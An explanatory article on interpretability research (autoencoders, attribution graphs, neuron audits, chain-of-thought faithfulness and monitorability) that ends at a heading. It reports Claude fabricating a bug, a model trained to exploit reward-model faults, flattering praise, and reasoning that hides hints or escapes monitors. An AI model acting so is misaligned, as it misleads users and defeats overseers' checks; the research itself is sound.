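AxBench, a benchmark that Christopher Potts and other Stanford researchers published in 2025, compared such methods on two Gemma models. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in text and steer the model into writing about it. Simple differences between averages were among the best detectors. For steering, nothing did better than asking for the concept in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test. A later paper reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple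 baselines at steering, so the ranking is still in dispute.

In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team had been among the main supporters of sparse autoencoders, but decided to give them a lower priority.

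These results weaken the case for using autoencoders to monitor known dangers more than the case for their original purpose, which was to find things nobody had thought of. A probe for flattery can't reveal a habit of mentioning goblins, and training on feedback often has unexpected side effects of this kind. An autoencoder might reveal the habit, but if it has no goblin feature, the developer can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it.

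### Explanations from random networks

A method that finds meaning everywhere can't show where meaning actually is. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 areas, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will appear to respond by chance.

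*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The researchers replaced all the weights in BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe could also predict this better than chance, even though the randomized network had never learned anything.

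A statistical correction removes the correlations, but the probe may still succeed. Random weights scramble a sentence without destroying all its information, so a probe may still detect words such as "awful". The probe then reveals something about the sentence, which the researcher wrongly attributes to the model. The paper also reviews earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Some features of trained models clearly come from what the model learned, but the usual summary scores often don't distinguish them from the rest.

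The paper's basic remedy is to run every analysis twice, once on the trained model and once on a copy with random weights. If a hypothetical probe is right 85% of the time on the trained model and 80% on the random copy, training accounts for only five of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats a coin toss. Researchers can also randomise only some layers to find out where a property appeared, or compare the model with an earlier checkpoint to find out when.

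Several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements, a deeper problem that the paper calls non-identifiability and that random copies don't solve. One cause is that a network may have more than one pathway that could produce a behaviour by itself. Two research groups could each find a different pathway, show that activating it produces the behaviour, and conclude that they had found the mechanism. The paper is a position statement with a small experiment of its own, but it draws on many earlier failures involving different methods.

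### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition, said in October 2026 that he had been wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers turned to autoencoders because they had misread a few early examples, and that they could have kept studying neurons directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up valued at $1.25 billion in February, which has an obvious interest in good news about the field.

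When he returned to the pictures that activated the neuron, he looked for a single feature they might share and saw a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

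The same 2020 paper described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata says it was the only published circuit of its kind. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons until a later layer read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network was not storing the feature there.

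Another problem was that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the model's design and weak tools for looking at it. He trained new versions with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also varied the size of the model by a factor of 300. Smaller versions had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. Superposition would predict that smaller versions pack unrelated things together, but they did not.

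For the neurons that still seem to have several meanings, he proposes a process called recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, and from there to something else. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

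Another neuron, in a frontier model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to Base64-encoded web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. The explanation had correctly predicted something about examples that seemed to contradict it, which is a good kind of evidence. However, this is only one neuron, and thezvi, whose long commentary is mostly favourable, thinks Cammarata goes too far in suggesting that nearly everything in a network works this way.

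### The 2023 and 2026 figures

The essay's most widely repeated comparison is with a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues now estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that responded to French when positive and to cookery when negative could count as two poles with one main job each.

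The two figures come from different models and count different things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL. He estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning, with a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points.

However, the test had changed. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron based on text that activated it. Another copy of GPT-4 used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on various texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the 1.7% were the neurons that scored above 0.7.

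A neuron can have one main function and still fail that test. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages. In an invented example, its activation is 10 for one passage about the *Titanic*, 6 for each of four passages about other voyages, and 0 for each of five unrelated passages. Someone given only the description "the *Titanic*" would predict 10 for the first passage and 0 for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.61, so the neuron fails. In 2026 it could pass as a neuron with one function and a related offshoot.

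| Estimate | What researchers counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's description predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

Better tools probably account for some of the increase too. In 2023, a neuron failed if GPT-4 described it badly or made bad predictions from a good description, and today's models would do better at both. These figures don't show how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from the change of standard.

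Older results also show how much the standard matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reported in 2022 that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in one of Anthropic's models. The share rose to 60% after the researchers changed the function inside each neuron, though they suspected that the change made some features harder to find. But when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis.

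Cammarata says the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. He also describes an error in the other direction. A tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier text, but the neuron was often signalling that the next word was "boat".

### The dispute over what the essay shows

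Some people at AI companies reacted as if the problem were nearly solved. One OpenAI employee wrote that the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability specialists were more reserved. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

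This is a serious objection because people can usually find a theme in a large enough list of pictures. Researchers could check for this by mixing the top examples from two randomly chosen neurons and using the same tools to look for a single meaning. If they found one for half of these mixtures, a figure of 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive. The V-shape reading has the advantage of also predicting what the neuron should ignore. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

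Nanda also worries that researchers can't easily guarantee they have found everything a neuron does, even if they can make sense of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't guess this from either label. Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article from MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher judgements. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

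Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% refer to different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable main function. Hilton is talking about how much of the model's workings anyone can explain, which would include how each neuron's inputs produce its activation and what later layers do with it. A researcher could know the main function of 90% of the neurons and still have little idea how the model produced a particular output. Neither number is precise, but on this reading both could be roughly right.

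Cammarata responded to the excitement by saying that some people had taken his claims too far, and that the work was neither unlimited good news nor a full solution. He and his colleagues promised a technical paper on language models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K3, but it had not appeared by 19 October, when MIT Technology Review published its article. Readers can browse his improved version of the image model InceptionV1, so the evidence from image models is stronger than the evidence from language models until other researchers can examine the method and repeat the audits.

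### Turning activations into words

Other researchers have tried to translate activations into text without labelling a fixed set of parts. In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the representations inside Claude that the model could put into words. The paper compared these representations to a global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind is a shared store that makes information available to many mental processes at once. The paper's main tool, the J-lens, picks out words that the model is inclined to produce soon, not just the next one.

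*You can see inside the model now. You still can't trust it*, a blog post by the design company ZURB, describes a case in which Claude failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. While Claude was writing that it would try a completely different tactic, the J-lens showed the words "panic" and "fake". The visible sentence contained no such warning, so a developer watching the J-lens would have had a reason to check the answer.

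The J-lens lists words that an activation makes more likely, and a word can be on the list because it often occurs in similar stories. The word "panic" therefore doesn't show that Claude felt anything, or even that panic caused the fabrication. Researchers can test a reading by changing the part of the activation linked to a word and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the word suggests. This is a better test than counting how often the listed words appear later in the answer, which would treat "fake" as an error if Claude never wrote it, even though that is when the reading is most useful.

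Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia now lists among its tools, turn an activation into ordinary text instead of the list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder produces. One language model reads the activation and writes a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The text might describe how several things are related, which a list of separate labels can't do.

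Training and testing both depend on how well the second model rebuilds the activation. A common score is

1 − ‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖² / ‖*h* − average *h*‖²

where the squared distances are added up over many activations. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always guesses the average. If the squared distances add up to 30 for the rebuilt activations and 100 for the average, the score is 0.7.

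A high score shows that the text contains information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. Suppose the description reads, "The user is a worried student who wants reassurance about an exam." The second model may be able to rebuild most of the activation from "exam" and "reassurance" alone, so "student" could be a guess. The two models might also come to use a phrase in a way no human reader would understand. Researchers can test individual claims by deleting or changing them and measuring whether the reconstruction gets worse. They can also give the model inputs for which they know the answer, such as a conversation with the user's occupation hidden in an earlier message, and count how often the description is right.

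A fluent description is easier to believe than a list of numbered features, so errors in it may do more harm. The dead-salmon paper recommends a comparison with a random network, which is useful here too. If the tool produces an equally convincing description of a random network's activations, its fluency is no evidence that it has extracted any information from the activations.

### Why labels do not explain an output

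Suppose all these problems were solved, and a developer had a correct label for every feature in a model trained on user ratings. A user shows the model a weak business plan, and it replies that the idea is brilliant. The developer looks at the activations and finds that the features for business plans, praise and a user who sounds unsure are strongly active.

That list fits several explanations. The model may have praised the plan because the user sounded unsure, or because training had made it praise all business plans. It may also have begun with a polite word and continued in the same tone, regardless of the user's doubts. The developer would want to respond differently in each case, since changing how the model treats anxious users would help only with the first.

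The developer can start by switching off the feature for unsure users. If the praise disappears, the feature contributed to it in this conversation. The developer still wouldn't know whether the feature affected the praise directly or through other features, or whether it would have the same effect when someone asks about a medical symptom. If the praise remains, another pathway may have compensated. As Exame notes, Anthropic acknowledged in its work on Claude 3 Sonnet that mapping a model's representations was not enough to explain all its computations. To choose between the explanations, the developer has to trace how features influence one another through the layers, from the user's words to the word "brilliant".

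## Tracing how a model produced a particular output

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps through which features lead to one token of a model's output. Anthropic published two papers on the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

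### Building an attribution graph

In a transformer layer, a block of neurons usually follows attention and processes the information at each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with a more readable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it takes the input to the neurons and predicts their output:

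predicted output of layer *n* = Σ *D*ₘₙ *z*ₘ, added up over layers *m* = 1 to *n*

Here *z*ₘ lists the strengths of the features in layer *m*, and *D*ₘₙ determines what they add to the output of layer *n*. A feature can act directly on all later layers, so a concept that the model strengthens over several layers may appear only once in the graph. The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active for an average token.

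The researchers then run one prompt. Since the substitute is imperfect, they add the difference between the real and predicted outputs at every layer, and they copy the attention shares from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With attention fixed, each feature's contribution to a later one is its strength multiplied by a weight. This contribution can differ from the effect of removing the feature. In an invented example, "Texas" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards the feature "say Austin", so it contributes 2. "State capital" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 3, for a total of 5. If "say Austin" is active only above 4, removing "Texas" leaves 3 and switches "say Austin" off, even though "Texas" supplied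 only 40% of its input.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They estimate a path's influence by multiplying the shares of input that each node supplies to the next. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 50% of the input to the output, that path has an influence of 20%. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers label and group by hand.

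To check whether this description of the substitute model also holds for Claude, the researchers turn a group of features up or down in Claude and see whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When Claude completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, its graph contains several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another determines the last digit, with a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third path of medium precision also contributes. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

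The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such intermediate steps because each feature starts by adding up its inputs. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair with a sum of 5 in a single step, so its total input was positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would together equal those for the first two pairs, because the same four numbers are used. At least one of them would therefore be positive too, and a feature with a threshold of zero would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

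The researchers checked the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal strength. When they did this to the features for a first number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path, which is better evidence that the two paths are separate.

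Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process.

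The same "6 and 9" feature was active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can test each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the features from examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as taking a "6 and 9" feature for a general "ends in 5" feature. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusals, which nobody can test as thoroughly.

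### Known and unknown names

In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it had no definite record of him. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks something. When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known names and known answers suppressed this group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

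When the researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport. Other tests fitted their explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths far above normal. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

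Still, this part helps explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The graph showed weak activity in some of the known-name and known-answer features, which partly suppressed "can't answer". When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Claude declined to name a paper. It had apparently recognised the name and treated this as a sign that it had the answer.

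Another case is closer to the problem of the flattered business plan. Researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When they asked this model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features related to the faults contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the effect came from general recipe features that had acquired a direct link to chocolate. Even so, suppressing the fault features changed the answer to "vegetables". With the graph, the researchers could distinguish a specific habit from a more general tendency to please reward models, and see that both affected the answer. But they already knew what the model had learned, whereas a developer looking for an unexpected effect of user ratings would not.

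### Parts of the computation that the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

One reason is the substitute's error. In Claude, the normalised error in reconstructing the neurons' output was 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers it was 11.5%. Without corrections, the smaller model's substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (These left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.)

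In a graph, errors appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. The researchers sent Claude a request for malicious software, written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered Claude's refusal.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of error by tracing the model's own neurons. This approach is more attractive if most neurons are readable, as Cammarata claims. But the method still treats attention as fixed when it calculates contributions, so it is also an approximation.

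When attention is fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular part of the text, which is especially important for feedback. In one test, a text mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after "Aunt". Claude predicted "Sally". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" had contributed, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt", which is the pattern an induction head detects. Similarly, a graph might show that a user's earlier correction contributed to an answer without showing why the model attended to it.

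*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to explain attention through pairs of features and add the result to the graphs. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Two tokens with 235 active features each could produce about 55,000 pairs.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. The answer to the question about Michael Jordan depended on the "can't answer" features staying off or weak. The researchers knew to look for these features only because they had compared that question with the one about Batkin.

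### Automating the analysis

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites one to two hours for labelling a graph. Patel and colleagues instead used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

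To test the groups, researchers gave a language model a description of a group and ten features, only one of which belonged to it. The model picked the right feature 81% of the time for automated groups and 67% for human-made groups of roughly similar size. This shows that the automated labels fit their features well, but not that the groups caused the output. A language model may also be better at using labels written by another language model than labels written by a person.

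Patel and colleagues therefore ran a second test on questions with a known intermediate step, like one that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Patel and colleagues' automated method found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 similar questions, and suppressing it made the correct answer less likely.

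That success depended on knowing what to look for. When the researchers instead collected 1,000 graphs of ordinary sentences, they had a language model select 10 for them to read and found two interesting. The method ignores how features influence one another. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers had already found, so it would probably have missed much of what makes the addition example informative. All these tests used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights.

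Arora and colleagues group neurons by what they do, using measurements of which earlier words affect each neuron and which next words it makes more likely. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the measurements from the description. On the capital-city questions, predictions made from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects on the next word, compared with 0.65 for predictions made from human labels. For the effects of earlier words, the descriptions and human labels did about equally well. The method also found groups of neurons responsible for Llama 3.1 8B giving harmful medical advice in response to a prompt. Arora and colleagues call the process fully automated, though they choose the number of groups by hand.

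They repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B, so automated tracing is not limited to very small models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for open-weight models, which lets more people do this work. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since reproduced and extended the work on attribution graphs.

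### Tracing longer outputs

An attribution graph explains one token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. A person spending an hour on each would need 500 hours. A language model could label the graphs for $25 to $300 at Patel and colleagues' prices, but someone would still have to work out what they show together.

The graphs also depend on one another. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude began the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The planned "rabbit" influenced Claude's choice of "like" earlier in that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

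*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing to longer reasoning by combining the graphs of selected tokens into one graph per sentence. This makes the work manageable but may miss important steps in the other tokens.

### Models with few connections

Some researchers have tried to make the model itself easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

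The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it well, holding everything else at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another had a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only the parts in such circuits, performance fell sharply.

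Another circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. In a simplified version, a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives an average of 0.05, the same as a simple list with one open bracket in 20 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted, before seeing it happen, that the circuit would make mistakes on long nested lists. The full model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Developers would want to use interpretability to predict failures in this way.

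But this method makes models much less capable. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the networks were simplified and the chosen tasks looked simple.

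Researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activations, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This strengthens the case for using sparse models to develop methods, but it doesn't make them competitive as products.

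### Several circuits for one behaviour

The non-identifiability that the dead-salmon paper describes also affects circuits, so there may be no single correct circuit to find. Arora and colleagues note that competing methods differ in which units they trace and how they measure each unit's importance. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from features may partly reflect abstractions the researchers chose instead of the model's own mechanisms.

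Graphs built with different transcoders can give readers different ideas of how the same computation unfolds. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and built one graph with a separate transcoder for each layer and another with a cross-layer transcoder. The first graph contained a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The second merged them into features in the first layer and hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other.

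The answer also depends on the definition of a circuit. Claude has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through "Texas". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each path adds 3 to the score for "Austin" and that Claude gives this answer whenever the score is above 2. Either path is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary. A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient circuit could report either path, while one looking for necessary parts would report neither.

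The main reply is that interventions can rule out some of the candidate explanations. The formulas *x* and *x*² give the same result when *x* is 0 or 1, so distinguishing them requires another value, such as 2, for which they give 2 and 4. Replacing "Texas" with "California" was a test of this kind. If Claude had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, it should still have answered "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento".

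Agreement between methods also helps. Arora and colleagues point out that studies of Claude and Llama, some based on features and others on neurons, found very similar two-step circuits for these questions. Researchers can also stop assuming that a single circuit produces each output. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work for almost every prompt they studied, so a graph with two paths to "Austin" may be accurate. Patel and colleagues treat tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, which would need separate tests.

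These replies are convincing for broad claims, such as that Claude uses an intermediate "Texas" step, but much weaker for details, such as whether a concept passes through one step or seven. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. One layer after an intervention, the substitute's predictions were reasonably similar to the original model's behavior, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

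### What tracing can explain in a frontier model

The most capable commercial model in these studies, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came out in October 2024. For such a model, knowing why it produced an output means having a partial account of one token in a short prompt, with a few steps confirmed by intervention. The account of the Karpathy mistake, for example, identifies a cause and a change that prevents the error, but not everything else that affected the answer. Anthropic may have traced newer models without publishing the results, but the published work includes no comparable account of a long answer from a current frontier model.

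In the business plan example, a graph could show how the features for an unsure user led to the flattering word "brilliant", but it would explain only that conversation. If the graph showed nothing suspicious, the developer still could not conclude that the model was safe, because Lindsey and colleagues think it very possible that their method would miss the computation that matters.

The method also requires a substitute, such as a cross-layer transcoder, that fits the model. Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder takes significant cost and effort, which can be spread over many prompts. After retraining the model, a developer would at least have to check that the old transcoder still fits. Tracing neurons avoids the expense of training a transcoder. But both kinds of graph are built from the model's current weights, so neither can identify which user ratings created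 a connection between an unsure user and praise.

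## Whether a model's own explanations can be trusted

Researchers can spend hours tracing how a model produced one token of an answer, but the model can produce an explanation in seconds. It may write a chain of thought before answering, which developers train reasoning models to do at length. A user can also ask afterwards why the model gave an answer, or ask about its internal state, such as whether it notices anything unusual. The model produces these explanations the same way it produces any other text, so they can sound convincing and still be wrong.

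### The hint test

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer, researchers plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

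faithfulness rate = changed answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers changed by the hint

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 800 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not show that an argument was complete.

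Young gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer than those in the Anthropic study. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies.

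The method of judging also matters a lot. Young judged the same answers in two ways. One method used Claude Sonnet 4, and the other used a keyword search, then a panel of three other models for the answers where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
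| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion. A model could therefore pass the keyword search by mentioning the professor, even if it then claimed to work out the answer independently and arrived at the professor's choice. By Claude's judgement, models were least open about the two hints that resemble social pressure, which are also the closest to a user pushing for a particular answer.

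Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without. Some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint, and a model that didn't mention the hint in such a case would have counted as unfaithful. But models also give unfaithful explanations when there are no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. It may give a plausible argument each time, but a tendency to say yes would explain both answers better. Reasoning models did this less often than others, but they still did it sometimes.

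### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought can be unfaithful in some respects and still help someone looking for a particular problem. Researchers call it monitorable if a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can use it to tell what the model is doing. For example, a monitor checking whether an agent is cheating on a coding test needs to see the plan to cheat, but not every consideration behind the agent's choice of words.

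In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues divide monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They had a language model score the reasoning of several frontier models on difficult problems, and the scores were high. However, reasoning can score high without faithfully describing how the model reached its answer. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, was easy to follow and led to the right answer.

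There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal more on hard tasks. While a transformer produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Suppose a model can carry out ten steps per token, each using the result of the one before. To solve a problem that needs 50 such steps, it has to write down an intermediate result at least four times. It could solve an eight-step problem without writing any reasoning.

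Copying a professor's answer takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing about it. The low rates at which models mention the hint in hint tests are therefore weak evidence that a model could plan a long cyberattack without revealing the plan in its reasoning.

This protection depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that calls monitoring a "fragile opportunity", points out that some models are designed to reason in activations instead of words. Part of their reasoning would be missing from the text even if nothing in training encouraged them to hide it.

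### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

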